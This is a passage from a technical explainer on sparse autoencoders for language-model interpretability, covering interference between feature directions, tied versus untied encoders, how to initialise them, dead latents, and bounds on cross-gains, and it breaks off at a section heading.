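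By the Welch bound, μ cannot be much smaller than 1/√n for any dictionary with m much larger than n. The worst-case condition therefore allows at most about √n/2 active features. For Google's Gemma 2 2B language model, which has width n = 2,304, the limit is about 24. Doubling this limit requires about four times as many dimensions.

A similar law holds for purely linear readouts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in k to read back every combination of k active features, while sparse optimization can succeed with a width linear in k, up to a logarithmic factor. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a million features, 100 of them active, where nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. These numbers come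 from formulas with unknown constants set to 1, so only their rough sizes are meaningful. Also, a thresholded encoder isn't a purely linear readout, since it can discard small errors.

### Interference between random directions

The worst case is unlikely because all k active features would have to overlap with the same latent by the maximum amount and with the same sign. In a high-dimensional space, most overlaps are far below the maximum, and positive and negative overlaps partly cancel.

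If the directions are random, an overlap d_iᵀd_j has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√n. The interference from k features of strength 1 is a sum of k such overlaps. Their variances add up to k/n, so the typical interference is √(k/n). For k = 50 and n = 2,304, this is about 0.15, well below a real feature's strength of 1. The worst-case condition could not guarantee the right support for 50 features in this space with any overcomplete dictionary of this kind.

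With typical interference of 0.15, an SAE can still make errors because it has many latents. If there are 16,384 latents and the interference is treated as normally distributed, a threshold of 0.5 gives an average of between five and six false responses per input, while only about one input in 65 loses a real feature. A higher threshold is better because inactive latents vastly outnumber active ones. At 0.6, the average input has about 0.4 false responses and 0.15 missed features. To keep the error rate fixed, n has to grow only in proportion to k, apart from a logarithmic factor in m.

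Xu and colleagues tested a single step with a random dictionary of 128 directions in 64 dimensions. Each input was the sum of k dictionary columns, each with strength 1, plus a little noise, and the encoder kept the k largest dot products. It missed an average of 0.35 features when four were active and 2.3 when 12 were active. The largest overlap between two columns in a dictionary like this is usually a little under 0.5, so the worst-case condition covers only inputs with one active feature. Thresholding still finds most of the active features beyond that limit, but its accuracy declines gradually as more features are active.

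Several theorems cover the average case instead of the worst case. The thresholding theorem in *Average Case Analysis of Multichannel Sparse Recovery Using Convex Relaxation* (2009) treats the coefficients as random and holds for any set of active features. It requires 2Rμ√k < 1, where R is the ratio of the largest to the smallest strength. With R = 1 and μ = 0.1, this allows 24 features instead of five. Averaging over the coefficients therefore weakens the dependence on k, but unequal strengths still make the condition harder to meet. The theorem applies to several signals that share their active features, however, whereas an SAE encodes one vector at a time. *Why Gabor Frames?* (2010) instead allows arbitrary coefficients and assumes that every set of k features is equally likely to be active. One-step thresholding then succeeds under conditions on the dictionary that a computer can check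 in polynomial time.

### Learning a dictionary with one-step codes

These results all assume that the encoder already has the right dictionary. An SAE has to learn the dictionary from the codes it computes, so false responses could distort the dictionary and make later codes worse. Arora and colleagues proved that this doesn't have to happen.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015), in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, wanted to explain why simple dictionary-learning methods work so well in practice. They analyse an algorithm that alternates between two operations:

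1. Compute codes by multiplying each input by the transpose of the current dictionary and setting every entry smaller than C/2 in absolute value to zero. Here C is the smallest absolute value that an active entry can have.
2. Move each dictionary column in the direction of the average remainder, x minus its reconstruction, weighted by the sign of that column's code entry.

The first operation is a one-step encoder with tied weights and a hard threshold. Arora and colleagues show that it finds the right support and signs with very high probability, even if every column is only within a distance of order 1/log n of the true one. They split each dot product into the feature's own contribution and the interference, as above. In their model the active entries are independent and have mean zero, so the variance of the interference depends on the sum of the squared overlaps. This sum is small enough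 to keep the interference below C/4 with very high probability.

Once the signs are right, the second operation moves each column almost directly towards its true position. The dictionary error then shrinks by a constant factor per round until it is of order √(k/n). The update uses only the sign of each entry as a weight, so it is less sensitive to errors in the values. Part of the remaining error comes from interference. Arora and colleagues can make it negligible by changing the encoder. When they update column i, they first remove the component along that column from the directions used for all other latents. The encoder is then no longer the transpose of the dictionary.

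The proof needs a good starting dictionary, and the paper gives a separate algorithm for finding one. The paper reports that random starting points often work in practice but has no explanation for why. The theorem also assumes that m is at most a constant multiple of n, that all features are active about equally often, and that pairs of features occur together about as often as they would by chance. For overlaps of order 1/√n, the theorem allows k to grow roughly as √n/log n. A further lemma shows that thresholding alone still finds the support when k is of order n/log n, provided all sets of k features are equally likely.

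SAE codes are nonnegative, so their active entries have a positive mean and the interference can have a nonzero average. As the formula for a trained bias showed, the bias can compensate for this average, so only the variation around it causes errors.

Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017), in *Sparse coding and autoencoders*, study an autoencoder with tied weights, a ReLU and a negative bias, whose encoder rows are close to the true feature directions. They prove that when the size of the bias is twice an upper bound on the average interference, the active latents match the active features with high probability. They also show that the expected gradient of the reconstruction loss is very small near the true dictionary, which suggests that training could settle there.

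Their conditions are still close to the worst case, since k times the largest overlap must be small compared with the ratio of the weakest to the strongest feature. Their simulations had at most about two features active at once and used a much smaller bias than the theorem prescribes. *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models* (2018) proves a similar result for ReLU codes and describes its limit on k as rather restrictive. The shrinkage from the negative bias also makes it hard to prove that learning succeeds. These theorems cover only particular dictionaries and distributions of codes, so they don't contradict O'Neill and colleagues' proof that one pass cannot recover every sparse code.

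The dictionary can also make thresholding easier or harder. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with 12 active features, the encoder missed 7.4 of them when it used a dictionary learned by K-SVD, a standard method that computes codes iteratively. When Xu and colleagues trained a dictionary for thresholding, with a penalty on overlaps between columns, the encoder missed 3.8. With the true dictionary, it missed 2.3. An SAE's dictionary is likewise trained together with a one-step encoder, though usually without an explicit penalty on overlaps.

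### Where real activations differ

The √(k/n) estimate treats interference as a sum of unrelated terms. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) point out in *SynthSAEBench* that features in a real network are rarely independent. Concepts that appear together in text tend to be active together, and a specific concept such as "golden retriever" implies more general ones such as "dog". If features that are active together also have overlaps of the same sign with a latent, their contributions add up instead of partly cancelling. Ten features of strength 1 with overlaps of 0.1 then contribute 1.0 in total, compared with a typical 0.3 if the signs are random.

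*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by studying the network itself. Interference behaves like unstructured noise when features are sparse and only weakly correlated. When features are strongly correlated, a network can arrange their directions so that interference reinforces the signal. A latent is then more reliable when its feature appears with the correlated features, but it would respond falsely when they appear without its feature. Barin-Pacela and colleagues find that SAE encoders fit the combinations seen in training and do worse on new ones, though they attribute most of the failure to the learned dictionary.

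Strengths also vary widely. O'Neill and colleagues note that representations in large models often have heavy-tailed distributions, in which a few values are far larger than the rest. For random directions, the typical interference is ‖z‖/√n, so the strongest features contribute most of it. In the example with 50 features in 2,304 dimensions, adding one feature of strength 10 raises the interference on every other latent from 0.15 to about 0.26. Papyan and colleagues suspect that the strength ratio matters less in practice than in their worst-case bound. They may be right for moderate ratios, but the two-feature example shows that a single strong neighbour can cause an error.

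Rare features are harder to detect reliably. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark, features are active on between 0.05% and 40% of inputs, before adjustments. In the example above, with random directions and a threshold of 0.5, each inactive latent responds falsely on about one input in 2,900. That is negligible for a common feature, but if a feature is present on only 0.05% of inputs, or one in 2,000, about 40% of its latent's responses are false. Raising the threshold to 0.6 reduces this to about 4%, which is one reason to give each latent its own bias.

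Random directions are also a poor model for features that resemble each other. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) finds that overlaps between strongly represented features are of order 1/√n, as they would be for random directions, while weakly represented features can have large overlaps that do not shrink as n grows. Even when directions are nearly random, the largest overlaps are too big for the worst-case guarantee. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso place 16,384 nearly random directions in 768 dimensions, and the average overlap between a direction and its closest neighbour is about 0.15. The guarantee then covers at most three equally strong features, but an average input in their benchmark has 34.

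Clusters are worse because interference from a single close neighbour has nothing to cancel it. An overlap of 0.6 with one active feature causes four times as much interference as 50 random features do in 2,304 dimensions. An encoder whose rows can point in different directions from the decoder columns could use a direction that overlaps less with the neighbour, instead of relying on a higher threshold.

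## Why start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder?

Before training, an SAE's dictionary is usually a set of random directions, so the encoder has no real features to detect, but a transposed encoder is still useful. With W = ηDᵀ, zero biases and η at most 1/L, the encoder computes ISTA's first step with a penalty of zero. ISTA's descent guarantee holds for any dictionary, so on every input the reconstruction Dz is at least as close to x̄ as the zero vector is.

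If the encoder W is drawn independently of the decoder D, the SAE starts out with a higher squared error, on average, than one that outputs zero. The squared error is ‖x̄‖² − 2x̄ᵀDz + ‖Dz‖². When W and D are unrelated, the middle term averages to zero and the last term only adds error.

### Tied weights, random starts and transposed starts

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, kept the encoder equal to the transpose of the decoder throughout training, with every direction at length one. Their encoder is therefore always ISTA's first step with step size 1 and a penalty of −b_i for latent i. They expected the direction that detects a feature to be the same as the one that represents it, or very similar. A single matrix also takes half the memory of two and leaves only one direction per feature to interpret.

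Tying also prevents the encoder from lengthening a row to compensate for shrinkage or turning it away from an overlapping neighbour. Cunningham and colleagues found that tying did no harm on the residual stream, the running sum that carries information between a transformer's layers. They also found that it sometimes reduced performance on activations from the MLPs, the feed-forward parts of the layers.

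Bricken and colleagues trained on MLP activations and did not tie the encoder and decoder matrices. They started both from PyTorch's default random initialization. After training, the encoder was not the transpose of the decoder, which they took as a reason not to tie the two.

In April 2024, Conerly and colleagues described a compromise in which they gave the decoder columns random directions, copied the transpose into the encoder and then trained both matrices freely. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did the same in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Hoagy Cunningham, first author on the tied-weights paper, also used this initialization in a comparison of SAE designs with Conerly in June 2024. Both later works call it "tied" initialization, although the matrices match only until the first update. The encoder starts as the ISTA step, and training can move it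 away from that step wherever doing so lowers the loss.

### How a misaligned latent dies

A latent is dead if it has stopped activating. Researchers often count it as dead once it hasn't activated for 10 million inputs. For negative inputs, ReLU's output and slope are both zero, so the reconstruction loss gives no gradient for the latent's encoder row, bias or decoder column. The latent can recover only if something else changes its input, such as a shift in b_d.

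To see why alignment matters, take a single latent with a decoder column of length one and a bias of zero. Let ℓ be the length of its encoder row and ρ the encoder-decoder cosine, and suppose that the data vary equally in all directions. When the latent outputs z_i, the component of x̄ along d_i is ρz_i/ℓ on average. Adding z_i d_i to the reconstruction therefore lowers the squared error by an average of

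z_i²(2ρ/ℓ − 1).

The latent helps only if ρ, the cosine between its encoder row and its decoder direction, is greater than ℓ/2, where ℓ is the length of the encoder row. With a transposed start ρ is 1, so the latent helps if its row is shorter than 2. PyTorch's default for a linear layer instead draws each weight uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, independently of the decoder, which gives encoder rows a length of about 0.58. The latent would then need a cosine above 0.29 to help. Two independent random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, positive or negative, so 0.29 is more than six standard deviations from zero.

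When the encoder and decoder are initialized independently, almost every latent therefore begins by adding error. Training lowers the latent's output to reduce this error, and the sparsity penalty lowers it further. Meanwhile, the decoder column turns towards the inputs that activate the latent. If the data are evenly spread, the average of these inputs, weighted by the latent's output, is parallel to the encoder row. Training would eventually align the two vectors, but the latent may stop activating first. Starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder avoids this risk because the vectors are aligned from the beginning.

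In February 2024, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread proposed a similar explanation for latents that activate extremely rarely. The hypothesis is that these latents "never found a useful decoder direction" and receive negative gradients whenever they activate. It does not explain why their encoder rows all point in much the same direction.

Bricken and colleagues had already noticed that rare, mostly uninterpretable latents form a separate group in a plot of each latent's activation frequency, its bias, and the dot product of its encoder row and decoder column. This fits the explanation, but the plot cannot show whether misalignment made the latents rare or the other way round.

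### Evidence that the transposed start helps

The most direct evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who found in ablations on TopK SAEs that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. To keep latents alive, they combined the transposed start with an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which trains the dead latents with the highest encoder outputs, typically 512 of them, to reconstruct the main SAE's reconstruction error. AuxK has a weight of about 1/32 in the total loss.

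Gao and colleagues tested the two measures on an SAE with 2 million latents and k = 32, trained on the small language model GPT-2 small. With either measure or both, the number of dead latents rose sharply at first and then generally fell during training. They attribute the reduction mostly to combining the two. Their largest SAE, with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4, ended with only 7% dead. The difference between 90% and 7% does not measure the effect of the transposed start, because the two figures come from different SAEs and language models, and the 7% also reflects the use of AuxK.

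In a separate ablation with about 128,000 latents, the transposed start substantially lowered the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues also tried scaling the encoder so that the first reconstructions were as long as the inputs. This had no effect with a transposed start and did slight harm without one. The harm makes sense because a reconstruction as long as the input but perpendicular to it has twice the squared error of a zero reconstruction. With a transposed start, scale probably matters little because it does not affect which latents TopK selects.

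Conerly and colleagues reported less than 1% dead latents in their April 2024 setup, without reviving any during training. But they had changed several other things since *Towards Monosemanticity* and had not tested every choice separately. They now raised the sparsity penalty from zero over the first 5% of training, which gives latents time to become useful before the penalty is strong. They also let decoder columns have any length and adjusted the penalty to match, which they considered the most important change. The result therefore shows that a transposed start can work well in combination with these other changes.

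### Restarting dead latents

Bricken and colleagues started their SAEs with unrelated matrices, but when a latent died they restarted it with its encoder and decoder aligned. They did this at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of a run of a million steps, for every latent that had been inactive over the previous 12,500 steps. The procedure, which they call resampling, works like this:

1. Compute the loss on 819,200 randomly chosen inputs.
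2. For each dead latent, draw one of these inputs with probability proportional to the square of its loss.
3. Scale the input to length one and make it the latent's decoder column.
4. Use the same direction for the encoder row, but give it 0.2 times the average length of the live latents' rows.
5. Set the encoder bias to zero and reset the optimizer's running averages for the changed weights.

The new latent starts in a direction that the SAE reconstructs badly. If live encoder rows have an average length of 1, the latent adds back a fifth of the component of x̄ along its decoder column. If no other latent reconstructs that component, this removes 36% of its squared error. Bricken and colleagues chose a short row so that the latent would respond only weakly at first and interfere little with the rest of the network. The loss still jumped after each resampling, and resampling too often made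 training diverge.

This procedure worked better than leaving dead latents alone or giving them new random encoder and decoder weights. The second comparison is close to a test of encoder-decoder alignment, but the resampled latents also differ from the random ones by pointing towards badly reconstructed inputs.

### How long the encoder rows should be

Starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose still leaves the scale to be chosen. In April 2024, Conerly and colleagues initialized the decoder columns with a fixed length c between 0.05 and 1. They described their choice of c as unprincipled and suggested 0.1 for most cases. They set the encoder to the exact transpose of the decoder and all biases to zero. They noted that the initial reconstruction loss grew with m, which might cause problems for very large SAEs.

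ISTA's step size explains this growth. When m is much larger than n, random columns cover all directions almost evenly, and DDᵀ is close to c²m/n times the identity. About half the latents are active, so the initial reconstruction is roughly c²m/(2n) times x. With c = 0.1, this is 0.5x when m = 100n and 5x when m = 1,000n. In the second case, the squared error is 16 times what it would be if the SAE output zero. Using Dᵀ as the encoder means taking a step of size 1, but at m = 1,000n the largest safe step, 1/L, is about 0.1.

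The recipe that Conerly and colleagues published in January 2025 avoids the problem. It draws the decoder's entries uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n and sets the encoder to n/m times the decoder's transpose. The note gives no reason for the factor n/m, but its effect is easy to calculate. Each entry of the decoder has variance 1/(3n), so a column of n entries has a squared length of about 1/3. Adding up the contributions of m such columns gives

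DDᵀ ≈ m/(3n) times the identity.

Without the biases and the nonlinearity, the SAE would therefore turn x into about (n/m) · m/(3n) · x = x/3, however large m is. For large m/n, L is also close to m/(3n), so the largest safe step is about 3n/m, and the factor n/m is a third of that. At smaller expansions, n/m is a larger fraction of the largest safe step, about 0.6 when m = 8n, because L is then well above m/(3n).

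If the columns had length one, the same factor would make the linear part return almost exactly x. This suggests n/m is meant to cancel the growth with m, and the remaining factor of one third is a side effect of drawing the entries from a uniform distribution.

The biases shrink the first reconstruction further. With them, each latent is active on a fraction p = 10,000/m of the inputs, so about 10,000 of the m latents are active at once. If the dot products are roughly normally distributed, a soft threshold that passes this fraction reduces the reconstruction from x/3 to about px/3. With 100,000 latents, p = 0.1 and the SAE's first output is about x/30. An output this small adds little error, and every latent is still active often enough to learn.

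To further reduce dead latents, Conerly and colleagues add a small penalty for inactivity, which gives inactive latents a gradient. They found this extremely helpful. Alignment at the start evidently does not prevent all dead latents. An aligned latent can still die later if other latents learn to reconstruct its inputs so well that little remains along its decoder column.

The recipe uses the transpose only when the network reconstructs its own input. Some related networks predict one layer's activations from another's. Their encoder rows and decoder columns belong to different spaces, so there is no reason for them to be parallel. For these networks, Conerly and colleagues draw the encoder's entries independently, between −1/√m and 1/√m.

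### Choosing directions from data

Random directions ignore the fact that activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A latent that starts in a direction with little variation has few strong inputs to learn from. Bhargava, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Data Point Initialization for Dictionary Models*, therefore build the starting directions from actual activation vectors. They draw one vector x for each latent, subtract the mean μ of the sample, and mix the result with a random vector r:

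w = 0.8(x − μ) + 0.2r.

These vectors become the encoder rows, and the decoder starts as the encoder's transpose. On an SAE with 524,000 latents, trained on a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that had only been pretrained, the method reduced the number of active latents per input by about 17% and the squared error by about 4%. Anthropic's earlier recipe already started with one matrix as the transpose of the other, so the gain presumably comes from the choice of directions. For a type of crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE but handles several layers together, the method reduced active latents by about 1% and squared error by about 2.3%, using a data share of 0.4 instead of 0.8.

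OSU NLP Group's *Datapoint Initialization*, the documentation of an SAE library, explains that each latent then begins with a region of inputs where it "wins" and receives some gradient. However, an activation vector is usually a sum of several features, which training still has to separate, and rare features may not appear in the sample.

Attention outputs are an extreme case of uneven variation, because they occupy only about 60% of the available dimensions. For these, OpenMOSS's *Sparse Autoencoder (SAE)*, the documentation for another library, recommends restricting the initial decoder columns to the subspace where the activations vary most, which has about half the full number of dimensions. It reports that this dramatically reduces dead latents. It also recommends trying a range of initial weight scales and keeping the one with the lowest squared error, which avoids the need for a formula.

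### Current recipes

The transposed start remains common, but there is no standard choice of scale or bias. *Training SAEs*, a practical guide by Stevens last updated in November 2025, recommends data-based directions with a transposed decoder, but keeps the default random encoder biases instead of setting them from activation frequencies. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) draws the encoder first, with entries between −1/√n and 1/√n, then copies its transpose into the decoder and scales the columns to length one. Both biases start at zero, and an auxiliary loss similar to AuxK trains up to 256 dead latents at a time.

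SAELens, a library for training SAEs, once had a separate setting for starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. The sample configurations in the library's current guide, Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, no longer include it. They specify the SAE's size, sparsity penalty and thresholds, and leave the encoder's initial direction to the library.

*Aligned Training* (2026) proposes a constraint that lasts throughout training but is looser than tying. The product of each encoder row with its own decoder column must always equal 1. For a column of length one, the method takes a freely trained vector a_i and computes the row as

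w_i = a_i + (1 − d_iᵀa_i)d_i.

The row is then d_i plus some vector perpendicular to d_i. Before the bias is added, a lone feature of strength s produces exactly s, as with unit-length tied weights. The row can still tilt away from other features, but it grows longer as it does. At an encoder-decoder cosine of 0.5, for example, its length is 2. Only the perpendicular part is free, so each row has n − 1 adjustable numbers instead of n.

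## Which direction should an encoder read when features overlap?

Initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder makes every latent read along the direction it writes. Feature i adds a multiple of d_i to the activation vector x, so the decoder column should be d_i. The encoder row has to estimate the feature's strength from x and ignore everything else in x. When features overlap, d_i is often not the best direction for this.

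Suppose that x is a sum of features, x = Σ d_j z_j. The dot product of x with an encoder row w_i is then

w_iᵀx = Σ (w_iᵀd_j) z_j.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, call w_iᵀd_j a cross-gain, the amount that one unit of feature j adds to the input of latent i. The self-gain, w_iᵀd_i, is the same product for the latent's own feature. Ideally the self-gain is 1 and every cross-gain is 0. A tied encoder with unit-length columns always has self-gains of 1, but its cross-gains are the overlaps d_iᵀd_j.

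### No more features than dimensions

For the earlier pair d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), one ISTA step activated latent 2 when only feature 1 was present. The ideal row for latent 2 satisfies w₂ᵀd₁ = 0 and w₂ᵀd₂ = 1. The first equation makes the first coordinate of w₂ zero, and the second then gives w₂ = (0, 1.25). Similarly, w₁ = (1, −0.75).

These two rows form the dual basis of d₁ and d₂. With a bias of −0.1 for each latent, they turn x = d₁ into the code (0.9, 0) in one pass, while ISTA only approached that code after many steps. Feature 1 now adds nothing to latent 2 at any strength, so the rows also work when the features have unequal strengths, where no fixed threshold was enough for the tied encoder.

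For any dictionary with linearly independent columns, which requires m ≤ n, the dual basis is W = (DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀ. If m < n, other encoders have the same gains, because the gains don't change when a row of W is shifted by a vector perpendicular to every column of D. The dual basis has the shortest rows of all these encoders.

Short encoder rows matter because x also contains noise. If the noise has the same variance in every direction, its effect on a latent is proportional to the length of that latent's encoder row. With a self-gain of 1, that length is 1 divided by the encoder-decoder cosine. In the example, the cosine is 0.8 for both latents, so the rows have length 1.25 and the noise in each latent is 1.25 times as large as with a tied encoder.

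For two unit-length features with overlap ρ, the cosine between each feature and its dual row is √(1 − ρ²), and the dual row's length is the reciprocal of that cosine. The length is 2.3 at an overlap of 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99. Longer rows amplify noise more, so cancelling the interference between two nearly parallel features can add more error than it removes.

### More features than dimensions

If we add a third feature in the same plane, with direction d₃ = (−0.6, 0.8), the row w₂ = (0, 1.25) responds to it with 1.0, as strongly as to its own feature, because d₂ and d₃ have the same second coordinate. The tied row responds with only 0.28. Latent 1's row, (1, −0.75), has a cross-gain of −1.2 from feature 3, compared with −0.6 for the tied row. Feature 3 cannot activate latent 1 falsely, because ReLU sets negative inputs to zero, but it can hide feature 1 when both are present.

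Every row for latent 2 with a self-gain of 1 has the form d₂ + t(0.8, −0.6), where t is any number. Its cross-gains are 0.6 + 0.8t from feature 1 and 0.28 − 0.96t from feature 3, and no value of t makes both zero:

| Row w₂ | Cross-gain from feature 1 | Cross-gain from feature 3 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| tied: (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| cancels feature 1: (0, 1.25) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
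| cancels feature 3: (0.83, 0.63) | 0.83 | 0 | 0.69 |
| smallest sum of squares: (0.49, 0.88) | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

If the encoder could know that only features 1 and 2 were present, the ideal row for reading feature 2 would be the one that cancels feature 1. For inputs with only features 2 and 3, it would be the one that cancels feature 3. Costa and Tolooshams point out that every set of active features has its own dual basis, so an encoder that uses the same rows for all inputs can only approximate these bases jointly.

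Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a general limit. If every self-gain is 1, then for any encoder and any dictionary

sum of all squared cross-gains ≥ m(m − n)/n.

The proof is short. The matrix WD contains all the gains, with the self-gains on its diagonal and the cross-gains everywhere else. It has m rows and m columns, but its rank is at most n because D maps every code into n dimensions. It therefore has at most n nonzero singular values. The sum of the diagonal entries, which is m, cannot exceed the sum of the singular values. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of that sum is at most n times the sum of their squares. The squared singular values add up to the sum of all squared entries of WD, which is m plus the squared cross-gains. Hence

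m² ≤ n(m + sum of squared cross-gains),

and rearranging gives the bound.

The condition on the self-gains is necessary because scaling down an encoder row is enough to shrink its cross-gains. Dividing the row by ten divides its cross-gains by ten, but it weakens the response to the latent's own feature by the same factor. With the condition, the bound limits cross-gains relative to self-gains.

For the three features in a plane, the bound is 1.5. The tied encoder has a total of 1.60, and the best possible encoder has 1.54. Most of the interference therefore comes from putting three features into two dimensions, and changing the encoder can reduce the total only slightly.

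A tied encoder reaches the bound exactly when DDᵀ is a multiple of the identity, which means the columns cover all directions evenly. Three directions at 120 degrees to each other meet this condition. Each pair has an overlap of −0.5, and the six squared cross-gains add up to 1.5. For such a dictionary, the tied row has the smallest possible sum of squares for each latent separately, so a free encoder can make some cross-gains smaller only by making others larger.

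The bound ignores the sign of a cross-gain, but the sign matters because ReLU sets negative inputs to zero. With the three directions at 120 degrees, a feature that appears alone gives the other two latents negative inputs, so the code is exactly right. Errors appear when two features are active together. If they are equally strong, each halves the other's response. An encoder can therefore reach the bound and still make no errors on inputs with only one active feature.

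### How much a free encoder can gain on average

The row with the smallest sum of squared cross-gains has a closed form, which Borobia and colleagues derive for any dictionary whose columns span all n dimensions:

w_i = (DDᵀ)⁻¹d_i / h_i, with h_i = d_iᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹d_i.

The smallest possible sum is 1/h_i − 1. The numbers h_i, called leverages, lie between 0 and 1 and add up to n, so we can think of h_i as feature i's share of the n dimensions. A feature whose direction has few neighbours has a large share and little interference. In the example, the shares are 0.58 for feature 1 and 0.71 for each of the others. An encoder can reach the rank bound only if all features have the same share, n/m.

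Random directions come very close to this bound. In seven random dictionaries that Borobia and colleagues measured, the best encoder's total was at most 0.05% above it. The bound can therefore be used to estimate how much untying could help. With random unit columns, a tied latent's squared cross-gains add up to about m/n, and the best row reduces this to about m/n − 1, saving a fraction n/m of the total. For 16,384 features in 2,304 dimensions, the saving is about 14%. With 50 features of strength 1 active, the typical interference would fall from about 0.147 to 0.137.

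That gain is small, and it shrinks as the dictionary grows. A structured dictionary leaves room for a larger gain. Borobia and colleagues also examined 40 released matrices, 24 from SAE decoders and 16 from the feed-forward layers of a language model. With the best possible encoder, their squared cross-gains were 0.6% to 20% above the bound. SAEs trained on a randomly initialized copy of a language model stayed within 0.7% of the bound, so the excess in the corresponding SAEs for the trained model reflects what that model had learned. The features in trained models evidently have unequal shares of the space. These figures are for the best encoder each dictionary allows, so they do not measure how well the SAEs' own encoders perform.

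### Taking the frequency of features into account

The sum of squared cross-gains counts every feature equally, but a feature that is rarely active causes little interference. An encoder can reduce its average error by moving its large cross-gains to rare or weak features.

Suppose the features are uncorrelated and the strength of feature j has variance v_j. The interference on latent i then has variance

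Σ v_j (w_iᵀd_j)²,

where the sum runs over the other features. Its average does not matter here, because the bias can subtract it. Let K be the covariance matrix of x, which is the sum of v_j d_j d_jᵀ over all features, plus the covariance of any noise. For a row with a self-gain of 1, the variance of w_iᵀx is w_iᵀKw_i. This equals v_i plus the variance of interference and noise together, so minimizing one minimizes the other. The solution is

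w_i ∝ K⁻¹d_i.

Ordinary linear regression gives the same direction. The row that predicts z_i from x with the smallest average squared error is K⁻¹Cov(x, z_i). For uncorrelated features, Cov(x, z_i) = v_i d_i, so this row is v_i K⁻¹d_i. It differs only in being shorter, because when the measurement is noisy, predictions closer to the average have less squared error on average.

The formula covers the earlier cases. If all features have the same variance and there is no noise, K is a multiple of DDᵀ, and the formula gives Borobia and colleagues' best row. If K is a multiple of the identity, the best row is parallel to d_i, so the tied encoder has the right direction. If the features are linearly independent and the noise is negligible, the formula gives the dual basis.

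With more noise, the best row turns back towards the decoder column. This is what happens to latent 2 in the two-feature example when both features have variance 1 and each row has a self-gain of 1:

| Noise variance in each direction | Best row w₂ | Encoder-decoder cosine | Cross-gain from feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost 0 | (0, 1.25) | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.1 | (0.08, 1.19) | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| 1 | (0.37, 0.98) | 0.96 | 0.37 |
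| very large | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.60 |

In an SAE, much of this "noise" would be other features, because thousands of weak overlaps spread evenly over all directions contribute to K as noise does. The formula therefore predicts that an encoder row turns away from a few strong, frequent neighbours and otherwise stays close to its decoder column.

In the three-feature example, suppose feature 3 has a hundredth of the variance of feature 1 because it is about a hundred times rarer. Without noise, the best row for latent 2 is about (0.01, 1.24). This row almost cancels feature 1, but its cross-gain from feature 3 is 0.99. The average squared error falls, but latent 2's activation no longer distinguishes feature 2 from feature 3. If feature 2 is as rare as feature 3, about half of the latent's activations will be false.

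When features appear alone with strength 1, the tied row does better once it has a threshold. Its responses to features 1, 2 and 3 are 0.6, 1 and 0.28, so a threshold of 0.7 leaves only the response to feature 2. The covariance formula gives the best linear estimate, but a threshold can remove interference that a linear estimate would have to cancel.

When features are correlated, Cov(x, z_i) is the sum of d_j Cov(z_i, z_j) over all features j, so the best row also uses features that tend to accompany feature i as evidence for it. In the two-feature example with a noise variance of 1, a correlation of 0.5 between the strengths raises the best row's cross-gain from 0.37 to 0.62, slightly above the tied encoder's 0.6, again with the self-gain scaled to 1. The latent becomes more accurate on average, but it responds more strongly when feature 1 appears without feature 2.

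### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists encountered the same distinction when interpreting linear models of brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) call the direction in which a signal appears in the data its activation pattern, and the weights that extract the signal its extraction filter. In an SAE, the decoder column corresponds to the pattern and the encoder row to the filter.

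Their simplest example has two measurement channels. The first records a brain signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the disturbance. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the filter is (1, −1), although the signal's pattern is (1, 0). The filter is again a dual basis vector, perpendicular to the disturbance's pattern (1, 1). Someone who read the filter as a map of the signal would wrongly conclude that the second channel contains the signal.

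In another example, two experimental conditions differ only in the mean of the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, which raises the correlation with the true condition from 0.83, for the first channel alone, to 0.92. Its weight vector (1, 2) has a cosine of only 0.45 with the pattern (1, 0), so a low cosine between filter and pattern need not mean either is wrong.

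Haufe and colleagues prove that one can compute the patterns A from the filters. With the filters as the columns of a matrix V and the outputs ŝ = Vᵀx,

A = K V Cov(ŝ)⁻¹.

The theorem assumes that the outputs are linearly independent and that the rest of the data is uncorrelated with them. If the outputs are also uncorrelated with each other, each pattern is parallel to K times its filter, so each filter is parallel to K⁻¹ times its pattern, as derived above. According to the paper, filters are proportional to patterns only when the measurement channels are uncorrelated. For this to hold for every feature, the channels also need equal variances, so that K is a multiple of the identity.

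An overcomplete SAE has more latents than dimensions, so the inputs to its latents cannot all be linearly independent, and the theorem does not apply to all of them at once. It does apply to one latent at a time, before the ReLU. Multiplying a latent's encoder row by the covariance of the activations gives the direction that varies with the latent's input. This direction should be parallel to the latent's decoder column if the encoder follows the covariance formula, although a nonlinear encoder can depart from the formula for other reasons.

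### The same design in learned ISTA

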